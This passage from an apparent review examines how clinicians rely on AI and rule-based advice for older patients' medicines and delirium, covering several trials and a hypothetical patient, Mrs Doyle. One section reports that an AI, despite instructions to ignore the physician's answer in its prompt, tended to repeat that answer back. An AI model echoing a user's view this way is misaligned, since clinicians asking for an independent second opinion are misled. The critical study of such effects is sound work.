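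This result may not count against deciding first in other settings, because the AI in this trial was much better than the physicians and nobody had planted errors in its output. Almost any arrangement that made physicians follow the AI more closely would have raised their scores. With a worse AI, or with patients it is poorly suited to, the same arrangement could lower them.

The radiology study that *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes fits this reading. Radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful. Agreeing less often helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right. Everett and colleagues did not report uptake and resistance separately, but in the clinician-first group the AI's input raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered them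 in 12.

The trial also found that the physician's answer influenced the AI's output when it was included in the prompt, even though the AI had instructions to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. If a surgeon types that Mrs Doyle should go to a nursing home and then asks for a second opinion, the AI may repeat his own opinion back to him.

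A fairly simple remedy, which the trial did not test, is for the software to produce its answer from the record alone and hide it until the surgeon has entered his. Neither would then influence the other's first answer, so their agreement would be stronger evidence that the answer is right.

Everett and colleagues credit the structured comparison for much of the benefit, because an earlier trial with the same vignettes and an ordinary chatbot had found no significant improvement. This is plausible, but the two trials enrolled different physicians, and about a third of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The 75% baseline also comes from the clinician-first group's own initial answers, so some of that group's gain may have come from reconsidering their answers.

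Patients may also be more accepting of AI when clinicians decide first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician in the vignette consulted it only after making an independent assessment.

### Forcing people to think

Asking users for their own answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that discourage users from accepting advice quickly. Other techniques make users wait for the AI's answer or withhold some of the information at first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), the standard early experiment, had 199 participants and compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation and with no AI. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did.

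However, cognitive forcing also made people less likely to follow correct predictions, so it produced no significant net gain over working without AI, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

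Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped participants more if they were high in "need for cognition", meaning that they like effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a later experiment on the risk that psychiatric patients become violent. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among its 373 participants, particularly those low in need for cognition. A hospital might therefore find that forcing annoys everyone but mainly changes the behaviour of those already inclined to think things through.

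Effort may explain much of this. The 2022 paper treats reliance as a trade-off between the work of checking and the expected gain. Forcing adds work, and the alternative is to make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with a combined 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. This agrees with Fok and Weld's argument about verification and suggests that hospitals should try easier checks before compulsory ones.

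How advice is shown matters more under time pressure. In a study that Jackson and colleagues review, a time limit worsened clinicians' diagnoses when they worked alone, but not when they had AI advice, because they relied on it. On a busy ward, a doctor who has to justify every medication decision in a text box will probably soon start entering the same stock phrase each time.

### Visible reasoning

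Some newer systems are "agentic", meaning that the software chooses and uses tools, such as a guideline search or a clinical calculator, while working on a case, and can display each step. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians prefer such systems. They used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, because it showed its tool use in more detail than its successors. Three physicians reviewed output for 315 cases with images, mostly from medical examinations and textbooks.

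The physicians compared o3's reasoning with and without tools, not knowing which was which. They preferred the version with tools in 84.1% of cases, and in almost 90% of treatment cases. The most common reason they trusted the reasoning was a search that cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected the reasoning, their most common complaint was that it was circular.

In one example, a young woman with asthma has a racing heart, for which the usual first drug is adenosine. The version with tools first proposed adenosine, then switched to verapamil after a search of the guidelines showed that adenosine is dangerous in asthma. Showing this step could help a doctor, who can check it without redoing the whole case.

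The evidence on over-reliance is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Physicians ranked the final answers of three systems (o3 with tools, o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o) by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first. This happened with 23.9% of the wrong answers from o3 with tools and 27.4% of those from o3 without tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

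Ranking also can't measure reliance properly. Physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, so a physician who would have adopted none of them still counts as over-relying on one. The physicians didn't give their own answers before seeing the AI's, so uptake and resistance can't be calculated. The tools also improved the answers as well as displaying the work. The version with tools was right 34.9% of the time, while the paper's counts imply about 22% for the version without, so physicians may partly have been responding to better reasoning.

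So far, visible tool use has been shown to win physicians' trust, and it might make them more likely to follow advice. That is no reason to assume it helps them reject wrong advice. A guideline search shown on the screen acts as a citation, and Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong answer with a relevant guideline beside it could be very persuasive.

### Training and expertise

Training needs no change to the software, but it has a poor record against over-reliance. In the earlier Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given flawed advice scored well below colleagues given sound advice, despite 20 hours of instruction. The 2026 trial admitted only physicians with at least 10 hours of training, and the confidence signals still made a difference, so training had left some over-reliance for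 the display to correct.

In the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, education about AI did not change clinicians' trust in it, and knowing more about AI had either no effect on their decisions or a harmful one. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which LLM support may have helped more when it came with AI training or a collaborative workflow. Medical schools have also started to teach students about AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attend a lecture on AI's limits and then do an exercise using a chatbot.

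These courses mostly teach how AI fails in general. A surgeon looking after Mrs Doyle would probably learn more from being taught how one particular system fails, for example that it misses anticholinergic drugs. He might also learn from reviewing the recommendations he accepted last month that a pharmacist later judged wrong. Jackson and colleagues found no study that gave clinicians feedback on their performance with AI, so the training most like ordinary learning from experience remains untested.

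Expertise in the medical subject seems to help people resist wrong advice. In two studies in the review, experts were less likely than others to follow it. Expertise had a much less consistent effect on how much AI improved overall performance. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two. This is roughly what one would expect if experts resist more bad advice but also make fewer mistakes for good advice to correct.

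### One sedative, three displays

Mrs Doyle has taken a benzodiazepine for sleep for years, which the STOPP criteria advise against. Suppose she should reduce the dose gradually, but the software sometimes wrongly advises stopping the drug tonight. Stopping abruptly could cause withdrawal symptoms while the team is trying to prevent delirium. The surgeon could see the recommendation in any of three displays. Nobody has tested these displays on this decision, so the predictions below are inferences from the experiments.

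| What the surgeon sees | If the advice is to taper | If the advice is to stop tonight |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction, with a line from STOPP saying that the drug is inappropriate | High uptake | Low resistance, because the line seems to support the advice |
| An instruction, with a traffic light based on three models | Higher uptake if the light is green, perhaps lower if it is red | Higher resistance if the light turns red, lower if it stays green |
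| A request for his own plan, then the software's plan beside it, with the drug chart and withdrawal guidance | Somewhat lower uptake | Higher resistance if he had planned to taper |

The first display is the riskiest when the advice is wrong. The quoted line is genuine and concerns the right drug, but it covers only whether she should be taking the tablet, not how quickly to stop. A surgeon who clicks on it will find what he expected. The wording of the advice may add to the problem. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed more with advice worded as an instruction than with a neutral statement of the facts. "Stop benzodiazepine" would then be more persuasive than "She has taken this for three years", whether or not stopping tonight is safe.

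The traffic light should do fairly well here. The danger of stopping a long-used sedative abruptly is textbook knowledge, so at least one of the three models ought to give the advice a low rating, although two high ratings could still keep the light orange. The traffic light would do much worse if the error came from the record. If Mrs Doyle's general practitioner had already started a taper but described it only in a letter that the software can't read, all three models might approve a schedule that starts again from the old dose.

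The third display requires the most from the surgeon, and how well it works depends on what he knows. If he writes "reduce slowly" and the software recommends "stop tonight", he has a reason to object and can use the withdrawal guidance to settle the matter. If he has never thought about the tablet, he will probably plan to continue it. Wrong advice would then replace one mistake with another, and the usual measure of resistance would exclude the case because his original plan was already wrong.

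For this surgeon, the withdrawal guidance probably matters more than the request for a plan. It takes a few seconds to read and would appear on the same screen as the advice to stop tonight, which it contradicts. The software could also show it in the other two displays.

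## Randomised trials of software advice on older patients' medicines

Clinicians in the experiments often followed wrong advice, but doctors in trials on real older patients have more often left good advice unused. These trials are relevant to geriatric care because the patients were old, took many medicines and, like Mrs Doyle, were mostly treated by doctors who weren't geriatricians.

The software in the completed trials below used fixed rules, not machine learning. The way busy doctors treated advice they didn't ask for is still relevant to newer systems. The errors are less comparable, because an LLM, unlike a fixed rule, can give a fluent, tailored reason for a mistake. Even if doctors rarely followed bad advice in these trials, they might follow it from an LLM.

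Older trials mostly measured prescribing. *Reducing Potentially Inappropriate Prescriptions for Older Patients Using Computerized Decision Support Tools* (Monteiro, Maricoto and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 16 studies, ten of them randomised. The tools consistently reduced inappropriate prescriptions, although the results of several studies were not statistically significant. Larger trials since then have also tested whether the tools reduce harm to patients.

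### SENATOR

SENATOR was a European project that built software to apply version 2 of the STOPP/START criteria. A researcher entered the patient's details, and the software compared the coded medicines with the coded diagnoses to find every rule that applied. According to the trial protocol, *The effect of SENATOR on incident adverse drug reactions*, the software's report had five parts: medicines to stop or change, medicines to start, interactions between drugs, interactions between drugs and diseases, and non-drug advice on preventing delirium.

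The SENATOR consortium's *Project Final Publishable Summary* reports that the developers checked the software on 20 cases against two physicians who applied the same criteria on paper. This tested whether the software applied the rules correctly, but not whether its advice suited a particular patient at a given time.

O'Mahony, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention of adverse drug reactions in hospitalized older patients*, randomised 1,537 patients in six hospitals in Ireland, Scotland, Belgium, Spain, Italy and Iceland. The patients took an average of just over nine medicines a day. All received usual care, and for 772 of them the senior doctors also received a single report from the software within 60 hours of admission. A researcher told the team about the report by telephone or in person, put a note in the record and sent an email, but the doctors could ignore the report.

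Within 14 days, 24.5% of patients in the software group and 24.8% in the control group had a probable or certain adverse drug reaction. The odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no difference (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.24). The groups also did not differ significantly in deaths, readmissions or quality of life. Doctors followed only about 15% of the advice, and the trial team thinks this is probably why the software made no difference.

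### Sensible rejection and under-reliance

A good doctor would have rejected some of this advice, so an uptake of 15% does not by itself show that the doctors failed. In Cork, a pharmacist and a physician later reviewed the records of all 204 patients in the software group and graded the software's 925 STOPP/START recommendations by relevance to the patient. *Computer-generated STOPP/START recommendations for hospitalised older adults* (2020) reports that they judged 61% to be potentially harmful, irrelevant or of possibly low relevance.

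Dalton (2019), in *Factors affecting prescriber implementation of medication appropriateness recommendations in hospitalised older adults*, reports how often doctors followed the recommendations in each grade. The table covers the 884 recommendations for which the researchers knew what the doctor did, and shows the most common type of advice in each grade.

| Relevance to the patient | Followed | Commonest type of advice |
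|---|---|---|
| Possibly harmful | 3 of 45 (7%) | Start an antiplatelet drug, though the patient already takes an anticoagulant |
| None | 20 of 171 (12%) | Stop a beta-blocker because of frequent low blood sugar, which the patient doesn't have |
| Possibly low | 60 of 319 (19%) | Stop a long-term, high-dose acid-reducing drug |
| Possibly important | 119 of 273 (44%) | Start an ACE inhibitor for heart disease |
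| Possibly very important | 53 of 76 (70%) | Start an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation |

The doctors rejected 89% of the harmful or irrelevant advice and followed 49% of the important or very important advice. They were clearly reading at least some of it and telling good from bad. (These rates resemble resistance and uptake but aren't the same, because nobody recorded what each doctor had planned before seeing the report.)

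Of the 629 recommendations that the doctors didn't follow, 193 were harmful or irrelevant, so it was sensible to reject them. Another 177 were important, and rejecting those looks like under-reliance. The remaining 259 were of low relevance, so either following or rejecting them could be reasonable. A doctor who followed all the important advice and nothing else would have had an uptake of 39%, so even ideal use of this software would have looked poor. Actual uptake in Cork was 29%, well above the average for the six hospitals.

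These counts are uncertain. Agreement among raters who graded the same recommendations was only fair (kappa 0.24), so some of the 177 were probably not important. The raters also worked from records that may have shown what the doctor decided. A recommendation counted as followed if the doctor made the matching change at any time before discharge, even if the report had not prompted it.

Some of the bad advice came from gaps in the rules or in how the software applied them. The software flagged beta-blockers in every patient with diabetes, although the STOPP rule concerns only those with frequent low blood sugar. The antiplatelet rule could have produced bad advice even with more complete records. If the software had been able to read the scanned letter about Mrs Doyle's stroke, it might have recommended an antiplatelet drug on top of her anticoagulant, which would raise her risk of bleeding.

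Mrs Doyle's sleeping tablet shows why "low relevance" is a difficult grade. The raters gave that grade to nearly half of all the recommendations about benzodiazepines, because stopping one may not be a priority in the first days of an acute illness. The advice might be right for her a month later, but SENATOR gave it only once, and a doctor who sensibly delayed acting on it was counted as not having followed it.

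### Three messengers in one hospital

Earlier results from Cork were much better. O'Connor, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2016), in *Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Adverse Drug Reactions in Older People*, tested version 1 of the criteria on 732 patients aged 65 and over. Adverse drug reactions occurred in 21.0% of the control group and 11.7% of the group whose doctors received advice, or one fewer patient with a reaction for every 11 whose doctors received it. Length of stay didn't change.

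In that trial a trainee geriatrician applied the criteria by hand, spoke to the treating doctors about every patient who needed a change, and left a printed report. Dalton compares it with a trial in the same hospital at almost the same time, in which a pharmacist gave the advice. The pharmacist used decision support software, according to Monteiro and colleagues. Adding SENATOR's Cork patients gives three ways of delivering similar advice in one hospital.

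| Who or what delivered the advice | STOPP/START recommendations per patient | Followed | Resulting changes per patient | Patients with adverse drug reactions, control v advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geriatric doctor | 1.25 | 83% | 1.0 | 21.0% v 11.7% |
| Pharmacist | 0.8 | 38% | 0.3 | 20.7% v 13.9% |
| SENATOR report | 4.5 | 29% | 1.25 | 24.8% v 24.5% (all six hospitals) |

The gap between 83% and 29% probably arose because doctors can't overlook a colleague who is standing there, as they can a report left unread in the notes or an inbox. The setting can't explain much of it, because the hospital was the same, although the SENATOR patients came about five years later. The timing of the advice can't explain the gap alone either. Doctors whom Dalton interviewed complained that SENATOR's report reached them when they weren't reviewing the patient's medicines, but the geriatric doctor also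 gave advice only once, within 48 hours of admission.

The relevance of the recommendations explains part of the gap. If the software had shown only its important recommendations and doctors had responded to them as they actually did, uptake would have risen from 29% to 49%, still far below 83%. The real gain might be larger, because interviewees said that a few irrelevant recommendations made doctors pay less attention to the next report.

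Who gives the advice probably matters as well, though the two earlier trials can't isolate this effect. The pharmacist spoke to the treating doctors about only a third of the patients and made many more recommendations of other kinds, so the low uptake may be due more to the lack of conversation than to the adviser's profession. In the pharmacist's trial, doctors followed 30% of the START recommendations for a new medicine, but 82% of those for a medicine the patient had been taking before admission that had been left off the hospital list. Doctors seem to have readily accepted corrections but been wary of a pharmacist's proposal to start something new, although restoring a medicine that another doctor chose is also an easier decision.

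The SENATOR team concludes that future trials should combine software with face-to-face advice from a trained physician or pharmacist. This is reasonable, but software can get doctors to follow more of its advice than SENATOR did, even without face-to-face support. In a study the team cites, by Quintens and colleagues, doctors at a hospital with fully electronic prescribing followed 56% of the advice when it came only from electronic prompts, and 83% when a pharmacist also checked for problems.

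Low uptake is a less certain explanation for SENATOR's result for patients. The geriatric doctor's advice had 83% uptake and cut the share of patients with a reaction by 44%. If the benefit is proportional to uptake, SENATOR's 15% uptake would cut that share by about 8%, from 24.8% to 22.8%, which the trial was too small to detect.

But the software made so many recommendations that, in Cork, even a 29% uptake led to more changes per patient than the geriatric doctor achieved. Counting only important changes, it led to about 0.8 per patient. If the number of changes were what mattered, reactions should have fallen in Cork nearly as much as in the earlier trial. We can't tell from the pooled result whether they did.

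The pharmacist's trial also weakens the case that greater uptake brings greater benefit. Doctors made less than a third as many STOPP/START changes per patient as in the geriatric doctor's trial, yet adverse drug reactions fell by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 9.3 in the geriatric doctor's trial. The pharmacist's other work, such as correcting the medicine lists, may explain some of that benefit. Both trials took place in the city where researchers had developed the criteria, and large effects in a single hospital with enthusiastic staff often shrink elsewhere.

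### OPERAM

OPERAM, a trial that aimed to prevent drug-related hospital admissions, put two clinicians between the software and the treating doctor. It enrolled 2,008 patients in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland who were aged 70 or over, had at least three chronic conditions and took at least five medicines (*Central Nervous System‐Active Medications and Risk of Hospital Readmission*). The trial randomised the treating doctors, so that each gave only one kind of care, and followed patients for 12 months (*Cost-effectiveness of a structured medication review approach for multimorbid older adults*).

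A physician and a pharmacist first established which medicines the patient was actually taking, then ran software with the STOPP/START rules and used the patient's records to remove advice that didn't fit. They discussed the remaining recommendations with the patient, took the ones the patient accepted to the treating doctor, and sent a written report to the patient's general practitioner (GP).

In their paper on version 3 of the criteria, O'Mahony and colleagues compare a share of patients with a share of recommendations. They report that doctors carried out at least one recommendation in about 62% of the patients who had any, and call this an improvement on SENATOR, where doctors carried out 15% of recommendations. If a patient has four recommendations, each with an independent 15% chance of being followed, there is a 48% chance that the doctor follows at least one. The real improvement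 was therefore probably much smaller than the two figures suggest.

Any effect on survival was also uncertain. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* reports a hazard ratio of 0.90 (0.71 to 1.13) for death from any cause, which is compatible with either a useful reduction in deaths or a small increase.

In a Dutch part of the trial, Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues (2022) followed 371 recommendations for 139 patients, who took a median of 11 medicines, and recorded why people refused. *Hospital physicians’ and older patients’ agreement with individualised STOPP/START-based medication optimisation recommendations* reports that the patient and the doctor both agreed to 61% of the recommendations, even though the team had already removed unsuitable ones.

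Patients accounted for 40% of all the disagreements, and for about 90% of those over benzodiazepines and similar sleeping drugs. Patients and doctors agreed to stop such a drug in 55% of cases. Patients who refused mostly said that they had taken it for years without side effects or that they depended on it. If Mrs Doyle understands the risk and still wants to keep her tablet, her doctor isn't under-relying on the software by continuing to prescribe it, although a trial that records only whether the prescription changed would count this as under-reliance.

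The conversations also revealed facts missing from the records. In 41% of cases where patients or doctors turned down a drug for osteoporosis, they did so because new information had made the recommendation inapplicable. This supports the earlier suggestion that talking to the patient is one of the best checks on software, although the trial team held these conversations and had more time for them than a ward doctor usually has.

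Agreement was about the same on surgical wards (65%) as on medical ones (60%). SENATOR interviewees had thought surgeons much less likely to act on advice about long-term medicines. Perhaps talking with two specialists overcomes that reluctance, but only 30 of the Dutch patients were on surgical wards, and surgeons may agree to a change without making it.

Some SENATOR interviewees thought that GPs were better placed to change long-term medicines. *Optimising prescribing in older adults with multimorbidity and polypharmacy in primary care* reports OPTICA, a trial of the OPERAM software in general practice. The software produced an average of 3.7 STOPP/START recommendations per patient, and GPs carried out an average of 1.0, or roughly 27%. This is about the same as in Cork, so moving the advice out of hospital evidently doesn't solve the problem of low uptake. GPs' most common reasons for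 refusing were that the current medicine was doing some good, that the advice didn't suit the patient, or that earlier changes had gone badly.

### MedSafer and the missing benefit

MedSafer, a Canadian system, had more success in changing prescriptions. It compares a patient's medicines and diagnoses with a set of deprescribing rules. *Medication Deprescribing in Patients Receiving Hemodialysis* explains that MedSafer's report lists the medicines worth stopping in order of potential harm and includes a tapering plan for those that can cause withdrawal. For Mrs Doyle, such a plan would guard against stopping her sedative abruptly.

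*The MedSafer Study* (McDonald et al., 2022) tested the deprescribing reports on 5,698 older patients. The trial ran in 11 hospitals from 2017 to 2020, according to the UHN Foundation's *Inpatient deprescribing reports decrease dependency on multiple medications*. Patients also received brochures about their medicines, so the results reflect the reports and brochures together.

Hospital Healthcare reports that doctors stopped or reduced at least one potentially inappropriate medicine in 55.4% of patients in the MedSafer group and 29.8% in the usual-care group. After adjustment, the difference was 22 percentage points (17 to 27). The usual-care figure shows that doctors stop many medicines without software, so some of the changes counted as following advice in SENATOR would have happened anyway.

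Patients didn't measurably benefit from MedSafer. Within 30 days of discharge, 4.9% of the MedSafer group and 5.0% of the usual-care group had an adverse drug event. After adjustment, the difference was 0.8 percentage points in MedSafer's favour (confidence interval from 2.9 points better to 1.3 worse).

The MedSafer trial could have missed a real reduction in adverse drug events. In every 100 patients, MedSafer led to deprescribing in about 22 who would not otherwise have had it. If those 22 had the usual 5% risk of an adverse drug event and deprescribing halved it, that would prevent about half an event per 100 patients. A trial would need more than 45,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting such a difference, and this one had 5,698.

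Halving the risk is also optimistic. Most patients take many medicines, and the one that the doctor stops may not be the one that would have harmed them. Stopping a drug can cause withdrawal or bring back the illness it controlled, which cancels some of the gain, and a GP may restart it. Many unnecessary medicines also do little harm in any one month. The MedSafer researchers, quoted in the Lown Institute's *How electronic tools can help deprescribe in the hospital*, argue that stopping such drugs still spares patients cost, waste and the burden of taking more pills.

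Short follow-up can't fully explain MedSafer's result, because the two earlier Cork trials found fewer reactions within a single hospital stay. Those trials had more reactions to prevent, since about one control patient in five had one, compared with one in twenty in the Canadian trial, which measured different events at a later stage. MedSafer's result doesn't show that deprescribing is useless, but hospitals have little evidence that buying such software will reduce harm in the month after discharge.

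Nursing homes may suit deprescribing better because the same staff can watch a resident for months. *Electronic Decision Support for Deprescribing in Older Adults Living in Long-Term Care* describes a randomised trial of MedSafer in five Canadian homes. The lead researcher's hospital, MUHC, makes a strong claim about prescribing in its announcement, *MedSafer triples success in reducing inappropriate medications, study shows*. The announcement also discloses that the researcher co-developed MedSafer and licenses it, which is a reason to repeat the trial independently.

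### An LLM for rural doctors

LLMs might solve SENATOR's relevance problem, because they can weigh facts that a fixed rule ignores. They might equally add mistakes, as GPT-4o did in the deprescribing test. Xia, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering rural physicians through an AI-assisted intervention for deprescribing in older adults*, say that most work on LLMs and medicines has been small and exploratory or based on old records. They have published a plan for a feasibility study in ordinary practice in Zhejiang province, China.

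About 30 rural doctors will use an AI agent with at least 150 patients aged 65 or over who have high blood pressure and diabetes and take five or more long-term medicines. The agent combines the DeepSeek-V3.2 model with Chinese treatment guidelines, an American list of risky medicines for older people, and data on interactions. At the start, after three months and after six, the doctor will enter the patient's diagnoses, medicines and test results. The agent returns suggested changes, the evidence for each and a follow-up plan. Nobody has yet validated the complete agent in rural practice.

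For every recommendation, the doctor must record whether they adopted it fully, partly or not at all. If they didn't adopt it fully, they must give a reason, such as the patient's preference, a more urgent problem, weak evidence or a safety concern. They must also record their own clinical reasons for stopping or reducing each medicine. Clinical pharmacists will review the agent's output daily and log its errors.

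Together, these records could help show whether doctors rely on the advice too much or too little, which SENATOR's 15% could not. Adopting advice that a pharmacist has marked as wrong is over-reliance, which Xia and colleagues name as a risk. If a doctor refuses sound advice, the stated reason helps to show whether this was under-reliance or respect for the patient's wishes. Many refusals for "competing priorities" would be a reason to give the advice at another time, while refusals over safety would be a reason for the developers to re-examine the agent itself.

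The plan has weaknesses as a test of reliance. Doctors won't record their own decision before they see the advice, so nobody can tell which changes they would have made anyway, and there is no control group for comparison. The reasons they give may be tidier than their real ones. Pharmacists will also warn doctors promptly about errors. This protects patients and gives doctors feedback they rarely get, but it may make them rely on the agent more carefully than doctors would without a pharmacist checking for errors.

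The main outcome is the change in the number of medicines each patient takes. This is easy to count, but a doctor would score very well by accepting every recommendation to stop a medicine, whether good or bad.

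## AI in working hospitals and clinics

Some hospitals and clinics already use learned risk scores and LLMs in routine care. Like the Zhejiang plan, several studies of these systems have no control group, so they can detect a change after the software was introduced but can't show that the software caused it. A hospital that installs a delirium model might also hire nurses, rewrite its sedation policy or start admitting sicker patients. Randomised trials are best at separating the software's effect from these other changes, and simple before-and-after comparisons are worst.

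The delirium, dementia and falls studies enrolled older patients, while the LLM trial and the colonoscopy study mostly concern other people.

### Ranking inpatients for delirium

The Mount Sinai Hospital in New York has had a specialist delirium team since 2016. Its members examine patients with the Confusion Assessment Method (CAM), a bedside check for sudden or fluctuating confusion with poor attention, plus either disorganised thinking or altered alertness. At first, they examined every eligible patient aged 60 or over outside intensive care, but had time to examine each one only once per stay. Delirium comes and goes, so a single examination can easily miss it.

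Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, describe the model that now decides whom the team sees first. Every day, for each patient aged 60 or over on these wards, it works as follows:

1. The software collects the patient's admission details, laboratory results, vital signs, electrocardiogram measurements and recorded observations, such as whether she knows where she is.
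2. It searches the last 12 hours of nurses' and doctors' notes for words linked to delirium and turns them into a score.
3. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, uses all of this to produce a risk between 0 and 1.
4. The patient list shows a risk of 0.55 or more in peach and a lower one in green. Staff can hover over the number to see what contributed to it.
5. The delirium team gives priority to the peach patients. After an examination, the patient drops out of the ranking for five days.

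In its first 13 months of use, the model had an AUC of 0.94. Only 19% of the patients it ranked high had delirium, but the CAM examination identifies the rest as false alarms. The examiner gets independent evidence from the patient and doesn't need to judge the model's reasoning, which makes her a much better check than a surgeon who reads a discharge suggestion on a screen. Friedman and colleagues don't report how often the team departed from the ranking.

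The study compares 13 months before the hospital used any version of the model with 13 months after it introduced the current one. It has no control group from the same period.

| Patients whom the team examined | March 2018 to March 2019 | March 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with a CAM examination | 3,992 | 3,031 |
| Delirium found | 184 (4.6%) | 519 (17.1%) |
| Median score for other illnesses | 15 | 24 |
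| Median length of stay | 6.8 days | 13.1 days |
| Received a benzodiazepine | 21.3% | 44.6% |
| Median daily dose among those who did (as diazepam) | 1.60 mg | 0.93 mg |
| Received olanzapine, an antipsychotic | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Median daily dose among those who did | 2.50 mg | 1.09 mg |

Mount Sinai claims a 400% increase in identified delirium cases in its press release, *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes*. But the detection rate rose nearly fourfold, an increase of less than 300%, and the number of identified cases rose 2.8-fold. Finding 335 more cases while examining about a quarter fewer patients is still a good result for a small team.

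### Why finding more delirium doesn't mean there is less of it

The detection rate is the share of examined patients who have delirium, so it depends on whom the team examines. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inpatients are delirious. If the team examines 200 at random, it will find about 10 cases, a rate of 5%. If the team uses a model to choose patients at higher risk, it might find 34 cases among 200, a rate of 17%, although the hospital still has 50 delirious patients. If staff successfully used the model to prevent delirium, the detection rate might fall.

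Detecting delirium helps the patient only if effective treatment follows. Friedman and colleagues don't report how long delirium lasted, how many patients died or how many could look after themselves afterwards. Length of stay nearly doubled, which they attribute to sicker patients and more delirium among those examined. That is plausible, but it also shows how different the two groups were. Adjusting for age, dementia and other illnesses can't fully correct for the change in how the team chose its patients.

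The sedative figures are even harder to interpret. Mount Sinai says the model led to safer prescribing, and daily doses of benzodiazepines and olanzapine did fall. But the share of patients who received a benzodiazepine more than doubled, and the share who received olanzapine rose more than sixfold. Doses of the other three antipsychotics studied did not change significantly.

Longer stays could also explain part of the fall in daily doses, because the study divides each patient's total dose by days in hospital. The same 10 mg of diazepam averages 1.4 mg a day over a seven-day stay and 0.8 mg over a 13-day stay. The study's adjustment did not include length of stay. Staff may well have become more careful with sedatives, as the delirium team had been urging, but these figures are not enough to show that they did.

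### The patients ranked low

Before the model was introduced, every eligible patient got a CAM examination, but now a patient whose risk stays in the green might never get one. This could lead to errors of omission, and the study reports no follow-up that would reveal them.

The model's published accuracy may be overstated. Friedman and colleagues report that it ranked 83% of patients with delirium as high risk and 90% of those without it as low risk. Together with the 19% above, these figures imply about 540 cases among 19,615 admissions, or 2.7%, which is close to the 519 cases the team found among the 3,031 admissions it examined. The calculation therefore seems to count almost all the patients the team didn't examine as free of delirium. If so, the 83% is too high, because some patients whose delirium was missed would count as correctly ranked low risk.

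The 2.7% figure is suspiciously low in any case. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* (Khan and Khan, 2026) cites a European estimate that about one in five hospitalised older patients has delirium, and an emergency department study in which doctors missed 76% of cases.

The quiet form of delirium is the most worrying. The model's strongest input is whether the patient is oriented, followed by the score from the notes. If a patient lies still and a nurse writes "sleeping comfortably", the model has little to detect. It can pick up signs that staff recorded but didn't connect, but not signs that nobody recorded.

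With fairly little extra work, Mount Sinai could also examine a random sample of green patients to estimate how many have delirium. In a sample of 300, the team would expect to find about three cases if 1% had delirium and 15 if 5% did.

Some of the model's accuracy may also come from recognising delirium that has already begun. *Daily Automated Prediction of Delirium Risk in Hospitalized Patients* (Shaw, 2025) tested a similar model on past records from 23,006 adults at Massachusetts General Hospital. That model's AUC was 0.92 for all patients but only 0.80 for those with no earlier delirium. Mount Sinai's team treats existing delirium, so a model that detects it suits their work. A ward that wants to prevent Mrs Doyle's delirium needs a warning before it starts, which is harder to produce.

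Other hospitals may not get the same results. Khan and Khan describe a review of 39 studies of delirium prediction in which the median AUC fell from 0.85 in the original data to 0.75 in new data. Only three of those studies tested a model in clinical use. Mount Sinai also had a trained team ready to act on the ranking, which many hospitals lack.

### Flagging possible dementia

The best-controlled study of a risk score for older people is *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomised nine primary care clinics in low-income areas of Indianapolis to three equal groups. The first group continued with usual care. The second used a machine-learning model to search patients' records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. The third used the same model and also invited patients to complete a ten-question form about memory, mood and daily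 life. The trial covered 5,325 patients aged 65 and over with no recorded dementia or mild cognitive impairment.

When the model or the form gave a positive result, the doctor received a message explaining the main reasons and recommending referral to a memory clinic.

| Within 12 months | Usual care | Model only | Model and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
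| Any diagnostic tests | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |

The model alone made no clear difference. With the form added, the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher than under usual care (95% confidence interval 5% to 64%). Boustani and colleagues suggest that the form may have increased doctors' trust in the model.

The form's role is puzzling, because only 476 of the 2,301 patients in the combined group (21%) completed it. Among the 1,825 who didn't, 290 received a diagnosis (15.9%), which leaves 65 among those who did (13.7%). So most of the extra diagnoses came from patients who never filled in the form, and its answers can't directly explain them. Perhaps a few cases where the form and the model agreed persuaded doctors to take the model seriously for everyone. Staff at the combined clinics might also have already been more interested in dementia. Boustani and colleagues found little variation between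 clinics, but with only three in each group, randomisation could easily have left some imbalance.

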